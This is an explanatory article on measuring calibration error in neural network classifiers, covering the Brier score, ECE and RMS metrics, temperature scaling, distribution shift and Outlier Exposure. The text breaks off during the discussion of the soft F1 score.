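# Calibration Error in Neural Networks and Its Measurement Under Distribution Shift

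## What it means for a classifier to be calibrated

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph or an email, to one of a fixed list of classes. Neural network classifiers usually also attach a probability to each answer. Calibration is the match between those probabilities and how often the answers are right. If a network gives 80% to each of 1,000 answers and about 800 of them are correct, it is calibrated at that level. Calibration error is the size of the mismatch. Researchers summarize it in one number using metrics such as expected calibration error (ECE) and root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, and they compute it both on data that resembles the training data and on data that does not.

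Calibration helps people and systems decide when to rely on a model's answer. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its pedestrian detector has low confidence. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, make a similar point about human overseers, who must decide when to trust a system and when to override it. Hendrycks and colleagues consider calibration harder on data unlike the training data.

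### From raw scores to confidence

The last layer of a classification network produces one number per class. These raw scores (also known as logits) can be of any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. With $K$ classes and raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to 1. Suppose a network produces the scores 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and toad. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network's answer is the class with the largest probability, here cat, and its confidence is that probability, 0.67.

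Accuracy is the fraction of answers that match the true labels, and it depends only on which score is largest. If all three scores double, the answer is still cat, but the confidence rises from 0.67 to 0.87. Two networks can therefore give the same answer to every input, and so have the same accuracy, with very different confidence. The softmax formula also doesn't ensure that answers given with 0.67 confidence are right 67% of the time, since it would turn even random scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Only a comparison with labelled data can show whether a network's confidence can be read as a probability of being correct.

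### The calibration condition

A classifier is calibrated if, for every confidence level $c$ between 0 and 1,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

That is, among all the answers to which it gives confidence $c$, a fraction $c$ are correct.

Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, cite an explanation of weather forecasts that the UK Met Office used to give on its website. Over a long run of days with an 80% forecast of rain, it should rain on about 80% of them, and one dry day among them does not make the forecast wrong. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, uses a numerical example to explain why a single case cannot show whether predictions are calibrated. A prediction with probability 0.7 is off by 0.3 if the event happens and by 0.7 if it does not, so it can never be exactly right. If the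 event happens in seven out of ten such cases, however, its frequency equals the predicted probability.

A rain forecast concerns a fixed event, while a classifier's confidence concerns whichever class it ranks highest. In *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022) remove this difference by defining the event as "the top answer is correct". The classifier is then a forecaster of that event, and the tools of forecast verification apply.

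### Reading a reliability diagram

Softmax confidence varies continuously, so few predictions share exactly the same value, and researchers cannot check the calibration condition separately at each $c$. Instead, they usually group predictions into bins, such as ten intervals of width 0.1, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy in that bin. A reliability diagram plots each bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, the points lie on the diagonal.

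The data behind such a diagram can be simple. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table of 123 rain forecasts that Hallenbeck published in 1920. Rain followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, so these forecasts were too low and their point lies above the diagonal. Rain followed 7 (23%) of the 31 forecasts between 20% and 29%, which is close to the forecast probabilities.

When the horizontal axis shows a classifier's confidence in its own answer, a point below the diagonal means overconfidence (for example, an average confidence of 0.9 when 70% of the answers are correct), and a point above it means underconfidence. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, considers overconfidence worse because it creates a false sense of security, and notes that one model can be overconfident at some levels and underconfident at others. For two-class problems like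 spam filtering, the axis often shows the probability of one fixed class instead. An overconfident spam filter puts its probabilities too close to 0 and 1, so its points on such a plot lie above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right.

Reliability diagrams can mislead in two ways. First, Guo and colleagues point out that the plot does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few cases. Even with 100 predictions in a bin, the measured accuracy has a standard error of up to 0.05. Second, the apparent gap depends on where each bin's point is drawn. Silva Filho and colleagues construct a case with eight predictions, four at exactly 0 and four at exactly 1, where the event happens in one of the first four and three of the others. Plotting the points at the centres of two wide bins, 0.25 and 0.75, puts them on the diagonal, so the model looks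 perfectly calibrated. Plotting them at the average prediction in each bin shows the true gap of 0.25.

### The top answer, each class and the whole vector

The condition above looks only at the largest probability. A network outputs a whole vector of probabilities, though, and one can ask more of it. The literature uses three versions of the requirement:

- *Top-answer calibration* (in much of the literature, "confidence calibration") is the condition already given.
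- *Class-wise calibration* applies the same test to each class separately. Among the inputs to which the model gives class $k$ the probability $s$, a fraction $s$ must belong to class $k$: $P(Y = k \mid p_k = s) = s$.
- *Full-vector calibration* requires that among the inputs that receive the same vector $q = (q_1, \dots, q_K)$, the classes occur in exactly those proportions: $P(Y = k \mid p = q) = q_k$ for every $k$. Lane lists "multiclass", "joint", "canonical" and "strong" calibration as other names for it.

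With two classes the three versions coincide. With three classes they come apart, as a small example from Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, shows. Their classifier outputs six different vectors, each equally often:

| Output for classes 1, 2, 3 | Actual class frequencies | Top answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 60% |
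| (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | (0.0, 0.7, 0.3) | 70% |
| (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 60% |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 50% |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.0, 0.3) | 70% |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 50% |

The confidence is always 0.6, and the last column averages 60%, so top-answer calibration holds. Class-wise calibration holds too. Class 1, for example, receives probability 0.1 in the top two rows, where it occurs 20% and 0% of the time, or 10% on average. Yet no row's output matches its actual frequencies. For example, when the classifier outputs (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), class 2 never occurs.

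Because the errors cancel within each group, neither of the weaker tests can detect them. This matters when an unlikely class calls for a different action. Vaicenavicius and colleagues imagine one car's classifier that outputs 0.9 for "no creature" and 0.1 for "person", and another's that outputs 0.9 for "no creature" and 0.1 for "animal". The top-answer test treats these predictions as the same, although a driver might respond to them differently.

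Full-vector calibration implies both class-wise and top-answer calibration. Class-wise calibration is usually more demanding than top-answer calibration, but does not strictly imply it. Silva Filho and colleagues give an example of 40 predictions that are class-wise calibrated, even though only 7 (35%) of the 20 predictions made with confidence 0.4 are right.

Researchers mostly measure calibration only for the top answer, partly because the strongest version is so hard to check. According to *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024), telling a perfectly calibrated vector from a badly miscalibrated one takes a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of classes, which makes it infeasible for a network with a thousand classes. ECE, as usually computed for neural networks, and the RMS calibration error that Hendrycks and co-authors report are both top-answer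 measures.

### Calibrated but uninformative

A model can satisfy even full-vector calibration without using its inputs. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) describes a set of ten images, seven of cats, two of dogs and one of a toad, and a model that answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 every time. The model is right seven times out of ten, so its calibration error is zero. If it also gives dog 0.2 and toad 0.1 every time, it passes the full-vector test as well. These probabilities are just the base rates, the overall frequencies of the classes. Because the model's confidence is the same for every image, it doesn't help identify the three that the model gets wrong.

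Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated if it outputs the true class frequencies among inputs that share the same summary, and any summary of the input will do, however crude. If the summary keeps everything in the input, the model is the best possible classifier. If it keeps nothing, the model always predicts the base rates. Between these extremes there are typically infinitely many calibrated models, some much more useful than others. An accurate model can also be badly calibrated, as when a network is right on 95% of images but always reports a confidence of 0.6. Some researchers therefore report a measure such as the Brier score alongside calibration error, because it also penalises a model that cannot distinguish one case from another.

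### When the data change

The probability in the calibration condition is defined over a particular population of inputs and labels, so a model can be calibrated on one population but not on another. For example, if we apply the unchanged base-rate predictor to a collection in which only 40% of the images show cats, its confidence of 0.7 is 30 percentage points too high.

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. A population's joint distribution $p(x, y)$ of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ factors into either $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ or $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sorts the common kinds of shift by which of these factors changes.

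In covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that learns from daytime images and then has to work at night. A model whose probabilities were right for every input would stay calibrated, since each image still has the same chance of each label. But the calibration condition only holds on average over inputs with the same confidence, and covariate shift can change the mix of those inputs. If the classifier met only the inputs behind the two 50% rows in the table above, it would still report 0.6 but be right half the time.

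In label shift, $p(y)$ changes while $p(x \mid y)$ stays the same. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) describes a model that learns to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays taken in summer, when the disease is rare, and is then used on winter patients. An infected lung looks the same in either season, but a borderline image should get a higher probability of pneumonia in winter because more of the patients have it. Label shift can be difficult to tell from covariate shift in practice. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) notes that a change in image characteristics, such as one caused by a new scanner, can alter a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in disease prevalence.

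In concept shift, the labelling changes, so $p(y \mid x)$ changes while the images stay the same. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) mentions health centres in one international project that grade the same scan by slightly different rules. A model that fits one centre's grades will then be wrong more often at another, with no change in its confidence. *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) points out that no test on unlabelled images can reveal the change, because the images can stay the same. Detecting it requires labels collected under the new rules.

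Out-of-class inputs belong to none of the model's classes. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a Chinese traffic sign shown to a detector built for European roads. (Terminology varies: *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses "semantic shift" for new classes and distinguishes it from covariate shift, while Valdenegro-Toro counts new classes as a form of covariate shift.) Softmax divides all the probability among the classes the network knows, leaving none for "none of these". Every answer to such an input is wrong, so the only calibrated confidence would be 0. But the largest of $K$ probabilities that add up to 1 is at least $1/K$, which is 0.1 for a network with ten classes. A softmax classifier that must always answer therefore cannot be calibrated on out-of-class inputs alone, and the most it can do is keep its confidence close to $1/K$.

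## 1950 to 2017: from weather forecasts to expected calibration error

The tools for measuring calibration come from weather forecasting. Around 1950 the US Weather Bureau was experimenting with rain forecasts stated as probabilities and needed a way to grade them. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was concerned that forecasters who know the grading scheme may hedge, announcing something other than what they expect to get a better score. Brier proposed a score meant to remove that incentive, and later statisticians showed that squared calibration error is one of its components.

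### The Brier score

Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities to $r$ possible classes on each of $n$ occasions. Let $f_{ij}$ be the probability of class $j$ on occasion $i$, and let $E_{ij}$ be 1 if that class occurred and 0 if it did not. Brier's score is

$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{r}(f_{ij}-E_{ij})^2$$

The Brier score is 0 for perfect forecasts and 2 for forecasts that are always certain and always wrong. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the ten forecasts of rain or no rain scored 0.19. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart would do best by giving rain a probability of 0.3 every time, and would score 0.42.

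With two classes, any error in the probability of rain is also an error in the probability of no rain, so the original formula counts it twice. Researchers now usually count it once:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(q_i-y_i)^2$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability of the event and $y_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 otherwise. This version ranges from 0 to 1, and Brier's two scores become 0.095 and 0.21. For a classifier's top answer, $q_i$ is the confidence and $y_i$ is 1 when the answer is correct.

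### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a number to a forecast and its outcome. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters can never improve their expected score by stating something other than what they believe, and as strictly proper if doing so always makes their expected score worse. The paper traces the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea to at least 1952.

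The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof is short. Suppose an event has probability $p$ and the forecaster says $q$. The penalty is $(1-q)^2$ if the event happens and $q^2$ if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The forecaster has no influence over $p(1-p)$, and $(q-p)^2$ is zero only when $q=p$.

Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. With the absolute error $|q-y|$, for example, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 0.7 but only 0.30 for saying 1, and so has an incentive to claim more certainty than they have.

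The negative log-likelihood is another strictly proper rule. It is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class, and most classification networks are trained to minimise it.

### Splitting the score into calibration and refinement

The same algebra works for a whole collection of forecasts. Group together all the cases with the same forecast $q$, and let $p_q$ be the fraction of them in which the event happened. The average penalty within that group is $(q-p_q)^2+p_q(1-p_q)$. Averaging over the groups, weighted by size, gives

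$$B=\mathbb{E}_q\big[(q-p_q)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_q\big[p_q(1-p_q)\big]$$

The left-hand term is the squared calibration error, and its square root is the RMS calibration error. The other term, refinement, is low when the event almost always or almost never happens within each group, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the event happens half the time in every group. Nguyen and O'Connor (2015) use this two-part form in *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models* and credit it to DeGroot and Fienberg (1983).

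A three-part version is older. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, divided the Brier score into uncertainty, reliability and resolution. Reliability is the squared calibration error again. In the notation of Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, with $\bar{o}$ for the overall frequency of the event,

$$B=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[(q-p_q)^2\big]}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[(p_q-\bar{o})^2\big]}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

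Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is. Resolution measures how far the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones, so greater resolution lowers the score. Refinement is uncertainty minus resolution.

Siegert also shows that the reliability term equals the drop in the Brier score when we replace each forecast with the observed frequency in its group. Brier's paper contains a case where this relabelling would have helped. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, it rained after only 50% of those that gave a probability of 0.8 or more, and after 7% of those below 0.2. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. But relabelling can't improve refinement, because it adds no information about which days will be wet.

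### Why calibration error is not a proper score

Brier recognised that forecasts can match the observed frequencies without being useful, like the constant "cat" answers described earlier. In his example, forecasting 0.3 every time gives a calibration error of zero but a Brier score more than twice that of the actual forecasts.

Calibration error isn't strictly a scoring rule, because it can't be computed for a single forecast. With unlimited data, forecasters get the lowest expected error by reporting the true probabilities, but they do equally well by always reporting the base rate. With a finite sample, reporting the true probabilities can give a higher expected error than reporting the base rate.

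Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, illustrate this with a sample of people, each with a true probability between 1/3 and 2/3. One forecaster says 0.5 for everyone. The average absolute gap between forecast and frequency is then only sampling error, about 0.004 with 10,000 people. Another forecaster reports each person's true probability. No two reports are the same, so each group of people with the same forecast contains one person, whose outcome is 0 or 1, and the average gap is at least 1/3. The truthful forecaster therefore has a much larger gap than the uninformative one, and also a larger gap than a miscalibrated forecaster who always says slightly more than 0.5.

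Grouping similar forecasts into bins reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If we replace all the forecasts with their average, they go into one bin, where overestimates and underestimates cancel. The measured error therefore stays the same or falls, whatever the outcomes were. Foster and Hart note in *Calibeating* that forecasters can always make their calibration score arbitrarily small, and recommend judging expertise by the Brier score.

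Hartline and colleagues also construct a calibration measure without this flaw. It cuts the probability scale in two at a random point, adds up forecast minus outcome on each side, and squares the two sums. Randomness in the outcomes adds the same expected amount whatever the forecasts are, so forecasting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected error. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that applying a truthful two-class measure to a classifier's reported confidence in its top answer does not give a truthful measure. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that when a forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast, no measure can be exactly truthful and still meet the basic requirements of a calibration measure.

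### Expected and maximum calibration error

Despite these limits, a number for calibration alone is useful to anyone who wants to correct it. Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014), in *Binary Classifier Calibration*, introduced two such numbers in order to compare correction methods, and used them again the next year in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*. They sorted the predictions into $K=10$ bins and computed

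$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}P(i)\,|o_i-e_i| \qquad \text{MCE}=\max_{i}|o_i-e_i|$$

$P(i)$ is the fraction of predictions in bin $i$, $e_i$ is their average predicted probability, and $o_i$ is the fraction of them for which the event happened. MCE stands for maximum calibration error. The quantity behind ECE is older, and Hartline and colleagues attribute it to Foster and Vohra (1997). Some researchers, including Kängsepp and colleagues, read the first E in ECE as "estimated", since the formula only approximates the true error.

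Naeini and colleagues worked with two-class problems, so their $o_i$ is the frequency of one fixed class rather than the accuracy of the top answer. In one of their simulations, a support vector machine classified 99% of 1,000 test cases correctly but was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.14 and an MCE of 0.35. Their correction method, Bayesian Binning into Quantiles (BBQ), averages over many ways of binning the predictions, and it reduced the two errors to about 0.00 and 0.03 with no loss of accuracy.

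For a worked example, take 1,000 answers from a network that reports only three levels of confidence:

| Answers | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.06, and the maximum gap is 0.10. The RMS calibration error squares the gaps before averaging:

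$$\sqrt{0.5\times0.02^2+0.3\times0.10^2+0.2\times0.10^2}=\sqrt{0.0052}\approx0.072$$

It is never smaller than the ECE, because squaring gives more weight to large gaps.

The Brier score of these answers is about 0.151, of which 0.005 is squared calibration error and 0.146 is refinement. Perfect recalibration would lower the score by only about 0.005, even though an average gap of six percentage points could matter to someone relying on the confidence. The two parts add up exactly to the Brier score here because all the answers in a group have the same confidence. Siegert explains that when confidence varies within a bin, terms computed from bin averages no longer add up exactly to the score.

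### Bins with equal numbers of predictions

Equal-width bins work poorly when most predictions fall within a small part of the scale. Nguyen and O'Connor encountered this problem with language-processing models, which give many probabilities close to 0 or 1 and few in between. The middle bins then hold so few cases that their observed frequencies are unreliable.

They proposed "adaptive" binning, which puts the same number of predictions in each bin:

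1. Sort the predictions by probability.
2. Cut the sorted list into bins of $\beta$ predictions each, and merge a smaller leftover bin into its neighbour.
3. Compute the average prediction $\hat{q}_i$ and the observed frequency $\hat{p}_i$ in each bin $B_i$.
4. Take the square root of the average squared gap, weighted by bin size:

$$\text{CalibErr}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}|B_i|\,(\hat{q}_i-\hat{p}_i)^2}$$

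The standard error of the frequency in a bin of $\beta$ predictions is at most $0.5/\sqrt{\beta}$. Nguyen and O'Connor used 5,000 predictions per bin, which keeps it below about 0.007. They also computed a confidence interval for the calibration error by repeatedly drawing new frequencies for each bin from a normal distribution and recalculating the error.

The choice of bins can change the measured calibration error. In the three-level example, using five bins of 200 would put 100 answers at 0.80 and 100 at 0.95 in the same bin. If accuracy at each level stays the same, that bin's gap is 0.06 and the RMS error falls from 0.072 to 0.070. The ECE stays at 0.06 because every gap is in the same direction. Nguyen and O'Connor called the choice of bin size a major unsolved issue, since large bins make calibration look better than it is and small bins make it look worse.

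One of their tests compared two simple classifiers that guessed from the words of a tweet whether it had contained a smiley. Naive Bayes, which treats the words as independent pieces of evidence, classified slightly better than logistic regression (F1 score 73.8% against 72.9%), but its RMS calibration error was more than twice as large (0.105 against 0.041). Hendrycks and co-authors later applied the same formula and kind of binning to neural networks.

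### Guo and colleagues test modern networks

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class problems. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that this was no longer true of the much larger networks then in use. They adapted ECE to problems with many classes by comparing the network's confidence in its top predictions with the accuracy of those predictions, using 15 bins of equal width.

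They measured 19 combinations of network and task. The image tasks were to recognize bird species, car models, house numbers (SVHN), the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and the 10 or 100 classes of small photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The text tasks were to sort news articles by topic (20 News and Reuters) and film reviews by sentiment, using two or five classes (SST). In the table, the number after a network's name is its depth in layers, and SD stands for stochastic depth, a training method that skips layers at random.

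| Task | Network | Test error | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ResNet 50 | 22.54% | 9.19% | 1.85% |
| Cars | ResNet 50 | 14.28% | 4.30% | 2.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet 110 | 6.21% | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet 110 (SD) | 5.64% | 4.12% | 0.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet 32 | 6.96% | 4.52% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet 40 | 5.91% | 3.28% | 0.33% |
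| CIFAR-10 | LeNet 5 | 15.57% | 3.02% | 0.93% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet 110 | 27.83% | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet 110 (SD) | 24.91% | 12.67% | 0.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet 32 | 28.00% | 15.00% | 2.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet 40 | 26.45% | 10.37% | 1.18% |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet 5 | 44.92% | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| ImageNet | DenseNet 161 | 22.57% | 6.28% | 1.99% |
| ImageNet | ResNet 152 | 22.31% | 5.48% | 1.86% |
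| SVHN | ResNet 152 (SD) | 1.98% | 0.44% | 0.17% |
| 20 News | DAN 3 | 20.06% | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Reuters | DAN 3 | 2.97% | 0.85% | 0.91% |
| SST, two classes | TreeLSTM | 11.81% | 6.63% | 1.84% |
| SST, five classes | TreeLSTM | 49.50% | 6.71% | 2.56% |

The paper became well known for the contrast between two networks on CIFAR-100. LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, misclassified 45% of the images but had an ECE of only 4.85%, while the 110-layer ResNet misclassified 28% and had an ECE of 16.53%. The ResNet's reliability diagram shows that it was overconfident. Most of the other uncorrected networks had an ECE between about 3% and 10%. The two below 1% also had very low test error, which leaves little room for overconfidence.

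### Temperature scaling

The last column of the table shows the effect of a very simple correction. Temperature scaling divides all of a network's raw scores by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax step:

$$\hat{q}=\max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j}e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. With the raw scores 2, 1 and 0 from the cat, dog and toad example, $T=2$ lowers the confidence in "cat" from 0.67 to 0.51. The order of the scores doesn't change, so the answers and the accuracy stay the same. To choose $T$, one runs the trained network on labelled examples it did not train on and picks the value that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood. This takes a fraction of a second.

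Temperature scaling reduced ECE in 18 of the 19 cases. The exception was Reuters, where ECE was already below 1%. Guo and colleagues also tried five other corrections, including BBQ. In their results, temperature scaling had the lowest ECE in 10 of the 15 image cases. In each of the four text cases, another correction had a lower ECE, usually by a small margin.

More flexible methods didn't reliably do better than temperature scaling. Vector scaling fits a separate multiplier for each class, but the multipliers came out nearly equal, so the two methods were almost the same. Much of the miscalibration in these networks was therefore general overconfidence, which a single number can correct. Matrix scaling fits a full matrix of weights, and it overfitted so badly on CIFAR-100 that the ResNet's ECE rose to 25.49%.

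Temperature scaling lowered maximum calibration error less consistently than it lowered ECE. For the ResNet on CIFAR-100, the maximum fell from 35.5% to 4.74%. On the five-class film reviews, it rose from 27.85% to 44.75%, while ECE fell by more than half. Guo and colleagues note that the maximum is very sensitive to the choice of bins and unsuited to small test sets, since a single bin with few predictions can determine it.

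### Possible causes of overconfidence

Guo and colleagues looked for the source of the problem by varying one feature of a network at a time:

- **Depth and width.** They trained ResNets on CIFAR-100 with different numbers of layers, and then with different numbers of filters per layer. Larger networks made fewer errors but had a substantially higher ECE.
- **Batch normalization.** This technique rescales the signals inside a network to make training easier. It slightly improved the accuracy of a six-layer network and made its calibration worse, under every training setting they tried.
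- **Weight decay.** This is a penalty on large weights, which designers had come to use less. In a 110-layer ResNet, more weight decay kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy was best.

Their explanation starts from the training loss. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the negative log-likelihood by becoming more confident. That loss is a proper score, so the true probabilities minimise it on average over the whole population, but on a training set the network has already fitted, near-certain predictions give the lowest loss. In one CIFAR-100 run, the negative log-likelihood on test images got worse late in training while the test error improved from 29% to 27%.

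This account fits the experiments, but Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim causality. Later work revised their broader conclusion that calibration gets worse as networks become more accurate. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that several newer families of image classifier were highly accurate and well calibrated, although larger models within most families still had a somewhat higher ECE.

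### Test data like the training data

The results for temperature scaling depend on Guo and colleagues' stated assumption that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. For CIFAR-100, they used 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for choosing the temperature and 10,000 for testing, all from one collection. Nguyen and O'Connor came slightly closer to testing under shift by training on tweets from early 2014 and testing on tweets from early 2015, but they did not measure the effect of the one-year gap.

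A temperature fitted this way corrects the average overconfidence on one kind of data. If the same ResNet were then given blurred photographs, its accuracy might fall much further than its confidence, and the unchanged temperature would leave it overconfident again. An ECE of 1.26% on ordinary CIFAR-100 test images doesn't measure this overconfidence, or how confident the network would be about a photograph of something outside its 100 classes.

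## 2018: Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich add inputs with no correct label

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, tested calibration on a mixture of ordinary inputs and inputs that belong to none of the network's classes. Most of the paper is about detecting the second kind, and the calibration experiment takes up only a short passage and an appendix. Its premise is that a deployed system will receive both kinds of input and should give calibrated probabilities on both.

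Nguyen and O'Connor had already published the error metric and the binning method in 2015. Hendrycks and colleagues added the test set and a training method that improved the results on it.

### Outlier Exposure

Hendrycks and Gimpel had proposed a simple detector in 2017 that flags an input as out-of-class if the classifier's confidence is below some threshold, but it makes many mistakes. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, a threshold that caught 95% of out-of-class images also flagged 34.9% of the ordinary ones.

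Outlier Exposure continues the network's training with a second collection of inputs, the outliers, which come without labels. For a classifier with $K$ classes, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

The left-hand term is the usual negative log-likelihood of the true class $y$. The term after $\lambda$ is smallest when the network gives every class the probability $1/K$. For example, if the network gives an outlier a probability of 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for toad, that term is 1.41, while three equal probabilities would give 1.10. The network therefore learns to spread its probability evenly over the classes for outliers. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images and 1 for text.

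For networks trained on SVHN and the two CIFAR datasets, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small photographs from the web. For Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, they came from a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues kept these training outliers separate from the test outliers, which included random noise, textures, scenes and images from other classification datasets. They also provide a cleaned set of 300,000 images in the paper's code repository as a substitute for 80 Million Tiny Images.

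The method works only if training on some outliers helps the network detect others, and on average it did. The false alarm rate for the CIFAR-10 network fell from 34.9% to 9.5%, while its classification error barely changed (from 5.16% to 5.27%). For CIFAR-100 the false alarm rate fell from 62.7% to 38.5%. The gains were much smaller when the test outliers closely resembled the ordinary data. With CIFAR-10 images as the outliers, the CIFAR-100 network's rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%, and a scene classifier became no better at rejecting unfamiliar types of scene.

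The variety of the training outliers mattered too. Ordinary images with added noise did not prepare a network for new kinds of outliers. Exposing a CIFAR-10 network to 30 classes from CIFAR-100 worked better than exposing it to 10, but using more than 30 added little.

### The three measures

To estimate the RMS calibration error, Hendrycks and colleagues sorted the $n$ answers by confidence and cut them into bins $B_1,\dots,B_b$ of about 100 answers each. With $\text{acc}(B_i)$ for the accuracy in a bin and $\text{conf}(B_i)$ for its average confidence, the estimates of the RMS and mean absolute (MAD) calibration errors are

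$$\text{RMS}=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{b}\frac{|B_i|}{n}\big(\text{acc}(B_i)-\text{conf}(B_i)\big)^2}\qquad \text{MAD}=\sum_{i=1}^{b}\frac{|B_i|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_i)-\text{conf}(B_i)\big|$$

The RMS formula is Nguyen and O'Connor's, applied to the top answer. They preferred squared gaps to a logarithmic measure because a logarithmic measure can grow without limit near a probability of 0. The MAD formula is ECE with equal-count bins. Hendrycks and colleagues chose such bins because confidence values are unevenly spread over the scale, and they included the MAD error as a version that penalises large gaps less severely. Their bins were far smaller than Nguyen and O'Connor's, which held 5,000 predictions each, so each bin has more sampling error.

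In the three-level example from the previous section, each bin of 100 contains only one confidence level. If all bins at the same confidence level have the same accuracy, the RMS error is again about 0.072 and the MAD error is 0.06.

Now suppose the same network also receives 1,000 out-of-class inputs and answers 200 of them at 0.95, 300 at 0.80 and 500 at 0.60. All of these answers are wrong:

| Confidence | Ordinary answers (correct) | Out-of-class answers | Accuracy on the mix | Gap |
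|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 (465) | 200 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| 0.80 | 300 (210) | 300 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 0.60 | 200 (100) | 500 | 0.14 | 0.46 |

The RMS error rises to 0.40, although nothing about the network has changed.

The appendix calls the MAD error an improper scoring rule because it uses absolute rather than squared differences. But the squared version isn't proper either, for the reasons given in the previous section.

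The soft F1 score deals with a different problem. If a network is right on 99% of inputs and always reports a confidence of 1, its RMS error is only 0.01, yet its confidence is no help in finding the mistakes. Let $c_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, and let $m_i$ be 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The score, which the appendix credits to Pastor-Pellicer and colleagues (2013) and to Hendrycks and Gimpel, treats $1-c_i$ as the network's estimate that answer $i$ is a mistake:

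$$\text{soft F1}=\frac{2\sum_i(1-c_i)\,m_i}{\sum_i(1-c_i)+\sum_i m_i}$$

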